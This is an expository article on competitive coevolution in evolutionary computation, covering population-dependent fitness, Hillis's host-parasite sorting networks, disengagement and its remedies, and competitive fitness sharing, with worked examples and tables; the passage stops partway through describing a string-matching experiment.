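# Fitness that depends on the population: competitive coevolution and how far its selection escapes the designer

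## Fixed fitness and fitness set by the population

Competitive coevolution is a method of automated search in which candidates compete against each other, and the results decide which ones reproduce. Researchers have used it to breed checkers players and robot soccer teams. It is a type of evolutionary algorithm, a family of methods modeled on biology, with a population, inheritance with small random changes, and more offspring for some members than for others. Most evolutionary algorithms score candidates by a measure of quality that a programmer writes before the run starts, whereas competitive coevolution scores each candidate by its encounters with others that are also evolving.

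### One generation

An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly scores, selects and varies a population. The population might start as 100 strings, each a random row of 50 zeros and ones. A scoring step gives every string a number, its fitness, which in a common classroom exercise is the count of ones. A selection rule then uses the scores to produce the next generation, for instance by deleting the 50 lowest-scoring strings and making two copies of each of the rest. Variation comes from flipping each copied bit with a probability of, say, 1 in 50, and in many algorithms also from splicing pieces of two parents together. As these steps repeat, strings with more ones leave more copies, some copies gain a one by chance, and the average count climbs towards 50, although no step specifies which bits to change.

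The word agent covers any member of such a population, be it a bit string, a neural network or a way of playing a game. Write p(t) for the make-up of the population at generation t, that is, the share of each type of agent in it. One turn of the loop is then

p(t+1) = S(F(p(t)), p(t))

F, the scoring step, takes the population and returns a fitness value for each agent. S, the selection rule, takes those values and the population and returns the next population. Random copying errors in S mean that two runs from the same start usually diverge. The population appears twice on the right-hand side. S uses it as the source of agents to copy. Ordinary and coevolutionary algorithms differ in how F uses it.

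For the bit strings, F treats the population as a mere list. It applies one function f(x) to each string x, and a string with 30 ones scores 30 in any company. In competitive coevolution F makes the agents meet. Write a(x, y) for the payoff to x from one encounter with y, under rules that the designer wrote. If x meets each type y in proportion to its share p_y, the fitness of x is its average payoff,

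f(x, p) = Σ p_y · a(x, y), with the sum running over all types y.

The population is now the opponent mix, the distribution of opponents against which F scores an agent at a given time. Often the opponents come from a second population that evolves alongside the first, and *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) treats this as the usual arrangement. The formula stays the same, except that the shares of the second population replace p.

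Algorithms seldom compute the full average. Each agent instead plays a few opponents, so its fitness is in effect an estimate from a sample, as *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) points out. The population that supplies those opponents is also evolving, so a score can change between generations either by chance in which opponents were drawn or because the opponents themselves have changed. Playing more games reduces only the effect of chance.

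People usually give up a fixed f(x) because nobody has one for their problem. A programmer who wants a strong checkers player has no formula for strong checkers, but can easily make two programs play a game. *Coevolutionary Principles*, a chapter in the *Handbook of Natural Computing*, describes the whole field as tackling problems with no known function for evaluating a solution, using algorithms that select on the combined outcomes of interactions. The drawback is that these algorithms have no explicit measure of solution quality.

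If fitness depends on the population, fit types can become more common while the population optimises no fixed objective. This conflicts with the common picture of evolution as a population climbing a landscape in which height stands for fitness, because the heights shift as the population moves. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025), a paper on evolutionary game theory, calls that picture a folk narrative and objects that it presupposes a fitness function, which need not exist. The paper instead describes a fitness "seascape".

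### Paper in two populations

Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest game that shows the effect. A win pays +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and each agent always plays the same move. Suppose that half the population plays rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors. A paper agent's score is

0.5 × (+1) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = +0.25

Now make scissors the common type, with a quarter of the population on rock and a quarter on paper:

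0.25 × (+1) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.25

Nothing about paper has changed. The same sums for the other two moves give the full picture.

| Move | 50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors | 25% rock, 25% paper, 50% scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | +0.25 |
| Paper | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Scissors | −0.25 | 0 |

Paper goes from the top of the ranking to the bottom. A little algebra shows what drives the change: paper's score minus rock's score equals 1 − 3 × (share of scissors). So paper ranks above rock as long as fewer than a third of the agents play scissors, and below rock once more than a third do. Paper beats rock in every direct meeting, and still the order of the two hangs entirely on a third type. (How the three shares then move over many generations depends on S.)

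### What the designer fixes and what the run supplies

The designer of that contest has made, or still has to make, five choices.

| The designer fixes | One setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Encounter rules | +1, 0 and −1 for a win, draw and loss | +3 for a win with rock |
| Who meets whom | Everyone plays everyone | Each agent plays one random opponent |
| How results add up | Average payoff | Worst single result |
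| Selection rule | Keep the best half, copy each twice | Offspring in proportion to score |
| Variation | One copy in 100 switches to a random move | No switching, so a lost type never returns |

The remaining factor is the opponent mix, p(t). The designer also sets the starting population, but each later p(t) follows from the one before it, and in practice the only way to learn the mix at generation 500 is to run the algorithm that far.

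These five choices strongly affect selection. If a win with rock scores +3, rock averages +0.5 in the first population above and overtakes paper, with every share unchanged. If each agent is scored by its worst result, all three moves get −1 in both populations, since each meets the move that beats it, and selection has no differences to act on. The pairing rule affects both the number of games and the rankings. Among 100 agents, a full round of everyone against everyone takes 4,950 games, while random pairing takes 50. *Evidence of coevolution in multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* (2009) notes that a change in who interacts with whom can alter the order of the fitness rankings. If agents sit on a grid and play only their neighbours, a paper agent surrounded by scissors scores −1 even in a population where rock is the most common move.

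### The order test

An agent's number of offspring depends on the rest of the population under any selection, even when fitness is fixed. If the algorithm keeps the best half, a string with 30 ones survives in a population whose median is 25 and disappears from one whose median is 35. Biologists call this soft selection. Frozen Evolution's *Selection frequency dependent*, an online text on evolution, describes it as survival that depends on how far and in which direction an individual's traits differ from the average member's. But under fixed fitness, a string with 30 ones outranks a string with 28 in any population.

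The other idea is that the order of two agents can itself change with who else is present. A fixed f(x) cannot produce this. It takes frequency dependence, meaning that an agent's fitness changes with the shares of the other types. That gives a test for any scoring scheme. Look for two agents x and y, and two populations p and q, such that

f(x, p) > f(y, p) but f(x, q) < f(y, q)

If such a pair exists, no fixed measure of quality reproduces the scores' rankings. Paper and rock are such a pair.

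A scheme can depend on the population and still fail the test, because its contests may only be an indirect way of ranking agents by a fixed property. Suppose each agent is a number and the higher number wins. An agent with the number 7 wins nearly every game against weak opponents and loses nearly every game against strong ones, but it never scores below an agent with the number 6 that faces the same opponents.

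A less obvious case comes from biology. Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation in Microbial Populations*, work through a game in which cooperators pay a cost c to provide a benefit b that others enjoy, while defectors pay nothing. With a baseline fitness of 1, full selection strength and a share x of cooperators, the fitness values are

cooperator: 1 + bx − c
defector: 1 + bx

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators have fitness 2.7 and defectors 3.7 when 90% of the population cooperates. When only 10% cooperates, the values are 0.3 and 1.3. Both depend heavily on the mix, but defectors are always ahead by exactly 1. A designer who keeps the best half would therefore get the same selection without the game, by always ranking defectors above cooperators. More generally, if no two strategies ever swap rank as the population changes, a fixed ranking can replace the contests, ties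 aside. Frequency dependence may still change the pace of selection under rules that use the size of the scores.

Dependence that fails the order test can still lower average fitness. In the same game, the average drops from 2.8 to 1.2 as defectors take over. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* traces the insight that selection can lower average fitness to the geneticist Sewall Wright, and splits the effect into two parts. As one type grows more common, average fitness changes by that type's advantage over its rival, plus the average change in the fitness values themselves. Under fixed fitness the second part is zero, so the average rises whenever selection favours a type. Here the defectors' advantage contributes +1 and the loss of cooperators' benefits contributes −3, so average fitness falls by 2 per unit of defector share.

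The test requires that only the other agents differ between p and q. If food in a simulated world moves to a new place every 50 generations, two foragers may well swap ranks because the food moved, even if their companions stay the same. Small samples can also produce a false swap. In the first rock-paper-scissors population, a paper agent that plays a single game loses it a quarter of the time, although paper has the highest true average of the three moves. And a game may allow swaps that never occur in a given run. As long as scissors stay under a third of the population, paper ranks above rock in every generation, and a log of that run would look just like a log of fixed fitness, at least for those two moves.

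A positive result does not prove that any contest took place, because the test detects frequency dependence from any source. Some designers, for example, penalize individuals that resemble the rest of the population, to keep it varied. A string with 30 ones can then have lower fitness than a string with 28 because it has many near-copies.

### Frequency dependence in biology

The idea that fitness can depend on the population is much older than its use in computing, and biologists have good field examples of it. The cichlid *Perissodus microlepis* eats scales it bites off the sides of other fish, and its jaws bend left or right. Fish with right-handed jaws are good at attacking the left flank of their prey. When these fish become too common, the prey guard that flank, so left-handed fish eat better and multiply. *Frozen Evolution* reports that the two forms occur in roughly equal numbers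 whatever the outside conditions. Thrushes have a similar effect on grove snails because they concentrate on whichever colour form is more common.

Both are cases of negative frequency dependence, in which a type's fitness falls as its relative abundance rises. *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution* adds that two types can coexist only if each is fitter than the other when rare. Their fitness order must therefore flip as their shares change, so lasting coexistence of this kind always passes the order test. If each type's fitness falls as its own share rises but one type stays fitter throughout, the other dies out.

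*Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding* argues that biologists often confuse a type's relative abundance (its share of the population) with its absolute abundance (its count). A population with a single genotype grows more slowly as it fills its habitat, but that genotype's share is always 100%, so the slowdown comes from crowding rather than frequency. Most evolutionary algorithms happen to avoid this confusion because they keep the population size constant, so an agent type's count and share rise and fall together.

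John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced evolutionary game theory in 1973, building on John von Neumann's game theory. Price had published a general equation for evolutionary change in 1970, but as Cremer and colleagues stress, it calculates the change in a population from given fitness values and does not specify where those values come from. In the notation above, it deals with S but not F. Game theory provided a form for F, in which fitness is a baseline plus the average payoff from encounters with everybody else. This is the f(x, p) of competitive coevolution with a constant added.

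F is hard to specify for a real organism. Budding yeast releases an enzyme that breaks sucrose into simpler sugars, and about 99% of those sugars drift off to neighbouring cells. The cooperator-and-defector model predicts that cells that don't make the enzyme should always win, because they save the resources needed to make it. Cremer and colleagues describe experiments by Gore and collaborators in which such cheating could be an advantage but was not necessarily the best strategy when other cells cheated too. Growth rises steeply with the first bit of sugar and then levels off, so fitness is not a plain sum of payoffs. Under a linear sum, cheaters would always be fitter, whereas with yeast's growth curve the fitter type depends on how many other cells cheat. A designer who decides how results combine into fitness makes the same sort of choice, with no organism to check it against.

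Selection is endogenous when its pressures arise from the evolving population itself and not from a criterion fixed beforehand. The order test bears on the second half of this definition. If no two agents can ever change places in the ranking, someone could have written it down before the run began. Rock-paper-scissors rules out such a ranking, but the designer still makes the five choices in the table before the run. The debate over coevolution is partly about how much of the selection pressure those choices account for.

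## Scoring solutions against evolving test cases

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, evolved candidate solutions to a practical problem, sorting, in one population and the tests for them in another. He called the solutions hosts and the tests parasites. Because sorting has a fixed goal that anyone can check, we can say fairly exactly what the parasites contributed.

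### Sorting networks

A sorting network is a list of comparisons that stays the same for every input. The numbers to sort are placed on numbered lines, and each step, called an exchange, compares the numbers on two lines and swaps them if the larger comes first. The list (1,2), (2,3), (1,2) sorts any three numbers. For example, it turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3. The hard part is finding the shortest list that sorts every input.

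Checking a network is easy, because one that sorts every row of zeros and ones also sorts any other input. Three lines have eight such rows. Without its last exchange, the network above fails only on 1, 1, 0. A network with 16 lines has 2^16 = 65,536 rows to sort.

Bose and Nelson published a network of 65 exchanges for 16 inputs in 1962 and conjectured that no shorter one existed. In 1964 Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, found networks with 63. Shapiro found one with 62 in 1969, and later that year Green found one with 60, which was still the record when Hillis wrote.

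### Evolution against random tests

Changing one exchange in a working sorting network nearly always breaks it, so a search confined to working networks can make almost no changes. Hillis instead searched among short lists of exchanges, most of which failed to sort some inputs, and scored each list by the percentage of inputs it sorted. He estimated that percentage from a random sample of inputs.

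Each network carried two lists of 60 exchanges, much as animals carry two copies of each chromosome. The network performed an exchange once where the lists agreed and performed both versions where they differed. Networks therefore had between 60 and 120 exchanges, and one with two identical lists would be as short as Green's. He also gave every network the same first 32 exchanges, because most of the best known networks begin with them. The other 28 positions started random, and with 120 possible pairs of lines for each, there are about 10^58 lists.

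The population was 65,536 networks (coincidentally also the number of binary inputs) on a grid whose edges wrap around. In each generation the algorithm deleted the worse-scoring half. The survivors mated with partners nearby on the grid, their offspring replaced them, and mutation changed about one site in a thousand. The score did not reward shortness, but long networks died out because a parent whose two copies differed passed on only one version of each exchange, so its offspring often lacked an exchange they needed.

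After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 exchanges, no better than Bose and Nelson's. Typically one design, or a few equally good ones, appeared early and spread to fill the grid. A strip of failed crosses separated the regions held by different designs, and progress usually stopped at that point.

### Adding the parasites

Hillis then placed a second population on the same grid, with one parasite at each site. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 inputs, scored by how many of them the network at its site failed to sort. The network was scored on the same inputs, so a parasite did better when the network did worse. The parasites went through the same cycle of selection, mutation and recombination as the networks.

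The best network from these runs had 61 exchanges, two fewer than Batcher's and one more than Green's. Runs without parasites tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but Hillis saw no such tendency in runs with parasites, even after tens of thousands of generations.

He gave two explanations. The first concerns local optima, designs that any small change makes worse. When a large group of networks shares a flaw, inputs that expose the flaw score well and multiply, and the group loses its advantage. He described the evolving tests as implementing a "frequency selective fitness function". Suppose network A fails on 100 of the 65,536 binary inputs and network B fails on 3,000 different ones. On 15 random tests, A fails 0.02 times on average and B fails 0.7 times, so A ranks higher. If A spreads, parasites that contain inputs it fails on leave more offspring. Once 10% of all tests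 are inputs A fails on and 1% are inputs B fails on, A fails an average of 1.5 tests in 15 and B fails 0.15, so B ranks higher. A's own frequency affects its score indirectly and after a delay, since against a given set of parasites A scores the same whether it is rare or common.

His second explanation is that parasites make testing more efficient. After the first few generations, almost every surviving network sorted almost every random test, so their scores hardly differed. If a network fails on only one binary input, 15 random tests per generation will detect the fault about once in 4,400 generations. Parasites that expose faults stay common, so a few tests per network are enough and each generation takes less computing time.

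The evidence for either explanation is weak. Hillis wrote that the runs with parasites were "consistently better and faster", but he gave no number of runs, averages or spread, and 65 against 61 compares only the best result of each kind. Adding parasites also changed several things at once: the tests adapted, each network faced only a few of them, and longer runs became practical because each generation took less computation. He had also tried varying the tests over time and across the grid without letting them evolve, but described neither in detail because evolving tests had given the most interesting results. Readers therefore cannot tell from the paper how much of the gain came from the tests evolving and how much from variety alone.

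### Controls on other problems

Pagie and Mitchell's *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search* isolated the source of the tests as a variable. The hosts were rules for a ring of 149 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. A cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its three neighbours on each side. A good rule turns every cell to 1 if most cells started as 1, and to 0 otherwise. No rule does this for every ring of every length, and the best one known at the time was right 86% of the time on rings of 149 cells.

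Evolution usually finds such rules in stages. The crudest rules give the same answer for every ring and are right about half the time. Block-expanding rules spread any long run of 1s (or, in other versions, 0s) over the whole ring and are right 55% to 72% of the time. The best rules, called particle rules, use interactions between larger moving patterns and are right at least 72% of the time.

Pagie and Mitchell put 900 rules and 900 starting rings on a grid and scored each rule on the nine rings closest to it. In one model the rings evolved, and in the other the computer drew new random rings every generation. The models were otherwise the same, and each ran 100 times for 5,000 generations. Particle rules appeared in 86 of the runs with evolving rings and 2 of the runs with random rings.

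A ring of mostly 0s with one solid block of 1s misleads a rule that spreads blocks. While block-expanding rules led the population, such rings were far more common among the evolving rings than chance would produce. In a third model, the share of 1s in each ring could evolve, but the computer arranged the 1s at random in every generation, so rings could not inherit a misleading block. This model found particle rules in 23 runs. Most of the advantage therefore came from tests that exploited particular faults in the rules, and a smaller part from tests whose general difficulty changed as the rules improved.

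In runs that found particle rules, the best rule averaged 0.76 on an independent random sample when the rings evolved fully, compared with 0.80 in the third model. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that hosts become less general when they evolve against very unusual tests.

The 2% for random tests may understate what ordinary evolution can do. Every share of 1s was equally likely in the random rings, which made many of them easy, whereas the final measure used rings split almost evenly between 0s and 1s. Most earlier studies, with or without evolving tests, found particle rules in 0% to 40% of runs.

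*An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning* (Williams, 2004), a master's thesis that Mitchell supervised, repeated an experiment that Pagie and Hogeweg published in 1997. The hosts were formulas in x and y, and the goal was to match a given surface to within 0.01 at all 676 points of a grid. Each parasite was a single point, and its score was the local formula's error there. A run succeeded if a correct formula appeared within 500 generations and lasted for at least 50. Williams compared five ways of scoring the 2,500 hosts.

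| Tests that decided a host's fitness | Successful runs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 9 evolving points near the host | 39 |
| All 2,500 evolving points | 26 |
| 9 random points | 7 |
| All 676 points, credit for each shared among the hosts that solve it | 6 |
| All 676 points | 0 |

The runs in the last row used the goal itself as the score, with about 75 times as many tests per host as those in the first row, and never succeeded. Their best formulas quickly took over the population and then improved only in small steps. Runs that used nine random points did a little better, so part of the benefit comes from using few tests.

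Shared credit is a form of fitness sharing, which lowers the reward for solving what many others solve. Williams measured the spread of behaviours among the hosts and confirmed that shared credit kept the population varied, but it produced only six successes, so variety alone does not explain coevolution's success. The gap between the first two rows suggests that local targeting mattered. When all hosts faced all parasites, the points kept returning to regions that the hosts had mastered and then lost.

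The replication gave mixed results. Pagie and Hogeweg had reported success in 9 of 20 runs (45%) with evolving points, 7 of 20 (35%) with random points and none with all points. Williams got 78% with evolving points and traced the difference to the starting parasites. The original experiment started them all at one central point, and when Williams did the same, the success rate was close to the original's. With random points Williams got only 14%, and this drop remained unexplained after a detailed review with Pagie's help. The original gap between evolving and random points was only two runs in 20, too small to show much, so the larger replication is better evidence for coevolution than the original study. Williams's thesis and the cellular automata study both tested Hillis's explanations on problems other than sorting.

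### When the parasites win everything

Parasites can also become too successful. If every parasite defeats every host, all hosts have the same score, so selection among them becomes random and harmful mutations accumulate. The parasites' scores are identical too, so selection among them is also random. This situation is called disengagement.

Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, explains why selection tends to push a population into this state. Shortly before it happens, most parasites beat every host they meet, and a few can beat only the weaker hosts. Those few are the only tests that still distinguish better hosts from worse ones. The usual scoring rule gives them the lowest parasite scores, so they leave the fewest offspring, and the hosts lose the tests they most need.

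Cartlidge demonstrated this with two populations of 25 strings of 100 bits, in which the string with more ones wins. Each string met five random opponents per generation. Scoring strings by their number of ones would solve this problem at once, and the contests never rank a string with fewer ones above a string with more when both face the same opponents. But mutation favoured the parasites, producing a one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for the hosts. In a typical run both populations came close to the maximum, then lost contact and drifted back towards 75 ones for the parasites and 50 for the hosts, the levels that mutation alone would give. When the parasites' bias was 90%, the populations lost contact within 50 generations and did not recover.

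Hosts that evolved against freshly drawn random strings hovered around 60 ones, which means that long periods of disengagement left hosts worse off than ordinary evolution would have. Most random tests are far too easy or far too hard, but a few always fall in the useful range.

Hillis reported no disengagement. His scoring may have helped, since counting failures over 10 to 20 inputs leaves fewer ties than a single win or loss, and the 32 seeded exchanges reduced his first networks' early disadvantage. Pagie and Mitchell designed their scoring to protect against disengagement. A ring scored nothing if its host, the local rule it was tested on, classified it correctly. If the host got it wrong, the ring scored more the further its share of 1s was from one half. Rings near one half are the hardest to classify, so the highest score went to the easiest ring that still defeated its host. This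 method works only where the programmer knows in advance what makes a test hard.

### Paying parasites to lose sometimes

*Learning lessons from the common cold*, by Cartlidge and Bullock, proposed a remedy that needs no such knowledge. It is based on the biology of virulence, the harm a parasite does to its host. A parasite that kills its host too fast may not spread. Cartlidge gives the example of the myxoma virus, which Australia introduced in 1950 to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of infected animals, but milder strains later took over.

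The thesis turns this into a formula. The algorithm divides each parasite's wins by those of the most successful parasite in that generation, which gives a score x between 0 and 1. The fitness of the parasite is then

f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

The designer picks λ between 0.5 and 1, and the curve reaches its maximum of 1 at x = λ.

| x, wins relative to the best parasite | Fitness at λ = 1 | Fitness at λ = 0.75 | Fitness at λ = 0.5 |
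|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

At λ = 1, a parasite's fitness always rises with its number of wins, as in ordinary coevolution. At λ = 0.75, a parasite that wins three quarters as often as the best one has the most offspring, and selection keeps tests that some hosts can pass.

In the game with bit strings, λ = 0.75 prevented disengagement in typical runs at both levels of bias, and the hosts ended up with around 30 more ones than hosts that faced random strings. Cartlidge also tested Rosin's earlier remedy, the phantom parasite, which slightly lowers the score of any parasite that wins all its contests. It reduced disengagement too, but less than λ = 0.75 or 0.5 did when the parasites had a large advantage.

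Lowering λ can reduce performance. Cartlidge ran a version with a single population, whose members play each other and so cannot disengage. After 600 generations, the strings averaged 99.1% ones at λ = 1, 94.8% at 0.75 and 75.1% at 0.5. The best setting is therefore the highest λ that still prevents disengagement. That value depends on how large an advantage the parasites have, which the designer may not know.

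The formula also does not repair a run that has already disengaged. If every parasite wins every contest, every x equals 1 and all parasites again have equal fitness. In 30 runs that Cartlidge deliberately started with disengaged populations, the time until they re-engaged did not depend on λ.

Cartlidge and Bullock tried an earlier version of the curve on sorting networks. Each network had 13 inputs and 45 exchanges and faced one parasite of 40 lists. Parasite fitness peaked when hosts succeeded 25% of the time. Over 30 runs per condition, the moderate parasites produced clearly better networks in populations of 25, and the advantage shrank as populations grew to 100. Disengagement would produce this pattern, because a small population is more likely to lose every contest by chance. Cartlidge and Bullock inferred disengagement from the pattern rather than observing it, and called their results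 suggestive rather than conclusive. Hillis's grid held more than 600 times as many hosts as their largest population, so he may have needed moderate parasites much less.

### Comparing two hosts against one parasite

Another remedy changes what counts as a defeat and leaves the parasites' incentives as they are. Miconi and Channon's *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm* describes an algorithm that picks two agents at random, has them compete, and replaces any agent that has lost N times. With two populations, they at first drew one agent from each. One side would find a workable method early, the method would spread, and the other side would then lose every contest. All the losing side's members collected defeats equally, so its evolution became random.

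They fixed this by having two members of one population meet the same opponent in turn. The member with the better score counts as the winner and the other as the loser, even if the opponent beat them both. A host that loses narrowly therefore outlasts one that loses badly. The comparison requires no extra contests on average. For example, after hosts A1 and A2 meet parasite B1, a single contest between A2 and a second parasite, B2, is enough to compare B2 with B1.

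Comparing two hosts that both lose requires a score that measures how badly each one lost, because they tie if a contest yields only pass or fail. In Miconi and Channon's test, simulated creatures made of jointed blocks competed for a box, and each creature's score depended on how close it ended up to the box compared with its rival. Hillis also compared hosts with hosts when he deleted the worse half, and his count of failed inputs gave some degree of loss, but neighbouring hosts faced different parasites.

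Disengagement disappeared, but the creatures were not clearly better than those from an older algorithm by Karl Sims, which scores every creature against the current champion of the other population. Sims's method also compares members of one population by their graded scores against a common opponent, and it had not disengaged in similar experiments either. The new algorithm's creatures won by a wide margin at first, but they lost when Miconi and Channon reimplemented Sims's method more faithfully, with harsher selection. Miconi and Channon then revised their own algorithm, which started more slowly but eventually drew level. The experiment supports using the new algorithm to prevent disengagement but gives little reason to expect stronger agents from it.

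### What Hillis set and what the parasites set

Hillis wanted a sorting network that fails on none of the 65,536 binary inputs. He could have scored every network on all of them, but that would have taken some 4.3 billion sorts per generation for the whole grid, compared with about a million using parasites. Since he had a fixed measure of quality, he did not use coevolution for the usual reason, which is the lack of one. He also chose the range of lengths, the first 32 exchanges, and the rules that paired each network with the parasite at its site, counted failures and deleted the worse half.

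These choices limit how far the parasites can rearrange the ranking. If network A sorts every input that B sorts and some others, A never scores below B on the same tests. A perfect network is first or tied for first in every population. But nearly every network in a long run has some faults, and when two networks each sort inputs the other fails on, their order depends on the parasites. Their ranking passes the order test, because a network that fails on 100 inputs can fall behind one that fails on 3,000 if the parasites concentrate on those 100.

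The parasites therefore determined which failures prevented a network from leaving offspring at a given moment. They have less influence once every network sorts every input. All parasites then score zero and drift, as Cartlidge notes, but a mutant network with a new fault is still at a disadvantage if the parasite at its site happens to contain an input that exposes the fault.

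## Sharing the credit for a win

Hillis's algorithm counted the inputs that a network sorted, so an input that every other network also sorted counted as much as one that all its neighbours failed to sort. Selection on such counts can lose a rare ability. If a host is the only one that can beat a certain parasite but does little else well, it leaves no offspring, and the population has to rediscover the ability once that parasite becomes common. Rosin and Belew (1995), in *Methods for Competitive Co-Evolution*, proposed competitive fitness sharing, a scoring rule that gives more credit for wins that few others achieve.

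### One point per opponent

Each opponent is worth one point, and all the agents that beat it split the point equally. The fitness of agent i is then

f(i) = Σ 1/N(j), with the sum running over every opponent j that i beats,

where N(j) is the number of agents in i's own population that beat j. Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, define N(j) as the number of times that opponent j lost, which is the same number if every agent plays every opponent once.

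Suppose that hosts A, B and C each beat parasites 1 and 2, while host D beats only parasite 3.

| Host | Parasites beaten | Raw wins | Shared score with one D | Shared score with three Ds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, each | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 2/3 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

D has the fewest wins, so selection on raw wins would eliminate it first, but it has the highest shared score. It keeps that lead only while it is rare. When two copies of D join the population, three hosts split the point for parasite 3, and each scores half as much as A.

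A and D swap ranks even though the parasites stay the same, so this scoring passes the order test. Counting raw wins against the same three parasites could not produce the swap, because A would have two wins and D one regardless of the rest of the population. In Hillis's system a network's spread affected its own score indirectly and after a delay, whereas sharing makes the effect direct and immediate.

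The designer builds this frequency dependence into the score to protect rare abilities, but an ability's value still depends on the run. Beating parasite 3 adds to a host's score the number of copies of parasite 3 divided by the number of hosts that beat it. The designer chose this formula, but the two evolving populations determine both numbers in it. If parasite 3 had three copies and D remained the only host to beat them, D would score 3.

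The formula settles some things in advance. A host that beats every parasite another host beats, and at least one more, always scores higher, so sharing can reverse the order of two hosts only if each beats a parasite that the other cannot. The hosts' total score is also fixed at one point per beaten parasite. In the example, the Ds together score one point out of three, so if offspring are proportional to score, they produce a third of the next generation on average, whether there is one D or twenty.

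A cruder selection rule can undo this protection. If the algorithm keeps the best two of the four hosts and makes two copies of each, D survives along with one of the others, say A, which gives two As and two Ds. Each A now scores 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and each D scores 1/2, so the next round of selection deletes both Ds, and sharing has preserved the rare ability for only one generation.

Sharing also rewards luck. If a game involves chance, a strong parasite may lose once to a mediocre host, and that host gets the whole point, as much as D gets for a win it can repeat every time. Repeating each pairing reduces the problem but requires more games.

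### Sharing by similarity

Competitive sharing adapts an older method, which Lubberts and Miikkulainen trace to Holland in 1975 and Goldberg and Richardson in 1987. That method divides an agent's raw fitness by the number of agents that resemble it, usually giving closer resemblance more weight. If fitness is the number of ones in a bit string, a string with 30 ones and three near-copies might get 30/4 = 7.5. The population then tends to spread over several good designs instead of crowding onto one.

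The designer has to supply this method with a measure of distance between agents and a radius within which they count as similar. A good measure is hard to find for neural networks, because two networks with very different connection weights may play identically, and two nearly identical networks may beat different opponents. Competitive sharing avoids the problem because it compares agents only by whom they beat. If A, B and C won their games with three unrelated designs, sharing based on similarity of design would leave each with its full two wins, but competitive sharing would still split the credit.

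A third term, resource sharing, comes from an analogy with species that share a limited food supply. *Resource Sharing and Coevolution in Evolving Cellular Automata* describes it as giving a larger part of a limited fitness resource to rules that solve problems few other rules can solve. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing*, treat resource sharing and competitive fitness sharing as the same technique. The problems need not evolve, however. When Williams shared the credit for all 676 points, the points never changed, but each was worth less when more formulas matched it. A designer can therefore have frequency dependence without coevolution, although sharing helped little by itself in that experiment.

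### Choosing opponents with different strengths

Rosin and Belew applied the same reasoning to the choice of opponents. If each agent can play only a few games, its opponents should together pose as many different problems as possible. Their method, shared sampling, picks the opponents one at a time. As Lubberts and Miikkulainen describe it, it first takes the individual that beat the most opponents in the previous generation. It then adds the one that did well against the opponents the first handled badly, and continues until the set is large enough.

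Suppose the parasites are now scored against only two of the four hosts. Shared sampling might pick A first, for its two wins. B and C beat the same parasites as A and would add nothing, so it would pick D second. Picking the two hosts with the most wins would never include D, and picking two at random would include it half the time. Without D, parasite 3 would win all its games and face no selection pressure to change.

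### Nim, tic-tac-toe and Go

In 1997 Rosin and Belew compared competitive sharing, shared sampling and a hall of fame, which stores strong individuals from past generations as opponents, in experiments on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps. The game has a known complete winning strategy, so researchers can check how close an evolved player comes to perfect play. Rosin and Belew analysed the results in terms of diversity, extinction, drift and progress in the arms race between the populations.

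Lubberts and Miikkulainen measured what each of the three methods contributed when they evolved neural networks to play Go on a small board. An earlier project had evolved Go networks against an existing program, and the networks stopped improving once they could beat it. Lubberts and Miikkulainen wanted opponents that would keep getting better, so they evolved hosts and parasites against each other. Each network's 100 hidden units came from a population of 2,000 evolving neurons, and a second population of 200 blueprints specified which neurons to combine.

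They then switched off one method at a time and recorded how many generations the networks took on average to beat GNU Go, a rule-based program.

| Method switched off | Average generations to beat GNU Go |
|---|---|
| Competitive fitness sharing | 29 |
| Shared sampling | 20 |
| Hall of fame | 12 |
| None | 7 |

Removing sharing hurt most, making the search about four times slower. In a separate comparison, networks that evolved directly against GNU Go took 18 generations to beat it and then hardly improved, while networks from a typical coevolutionary run took 5 and kept improving. Coevolution without sharing took 29 generations on average, so it looks slower than training directly against the program, although the 18 comes from only one comparison.

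The table measures how quickly networks reached a low standard rather than how strong they became, because GNU Go was not built for such small boards and every version of the system beat it. Human players could still beat the networks fairly easily. The paper does not give the number of runs behind each average or the spread between them. It also measures the saving in generations, but the hall of fame adds games to each generation, so the saving in computing time could be smaller. All versions gave the weaker side bonus points to keep games close, which may have helped keep selection going.

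Lubberts and Miikkulainen picked the individual with the most wins in each generation for their hall of fame, rather than the one with the highest fitness. Shared fitness is a poor measure of strength, since D can rank first with a single win.

### Sharing and disengagement

Sharing keeps hosts different from one another, but it cannot always prevent disengagement, which is a loss of differences in score. If every host loses to every parasite, no host has any points to share. If every host beats every parasite, each point is split equally among all the hosts, so their scores are identical. In both cases, selection has no differences in score to act on, even if the hosts vary enormously in design.

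Cartlidge and Bullock compared sharing with their own remedy of rewarding parasites for moderate success. They used a matching game between two populations of 50 strings, each 100 bits long. A host tries to match a parasite's bits, but the only positions that count are either those where the parasite has ones or those where it has zeros. The host wins if it matches at least 30 of them. The more ones a parasite has, the more likely its ones are to count. The chance is 50% with 50 ones and about 88% with 57.

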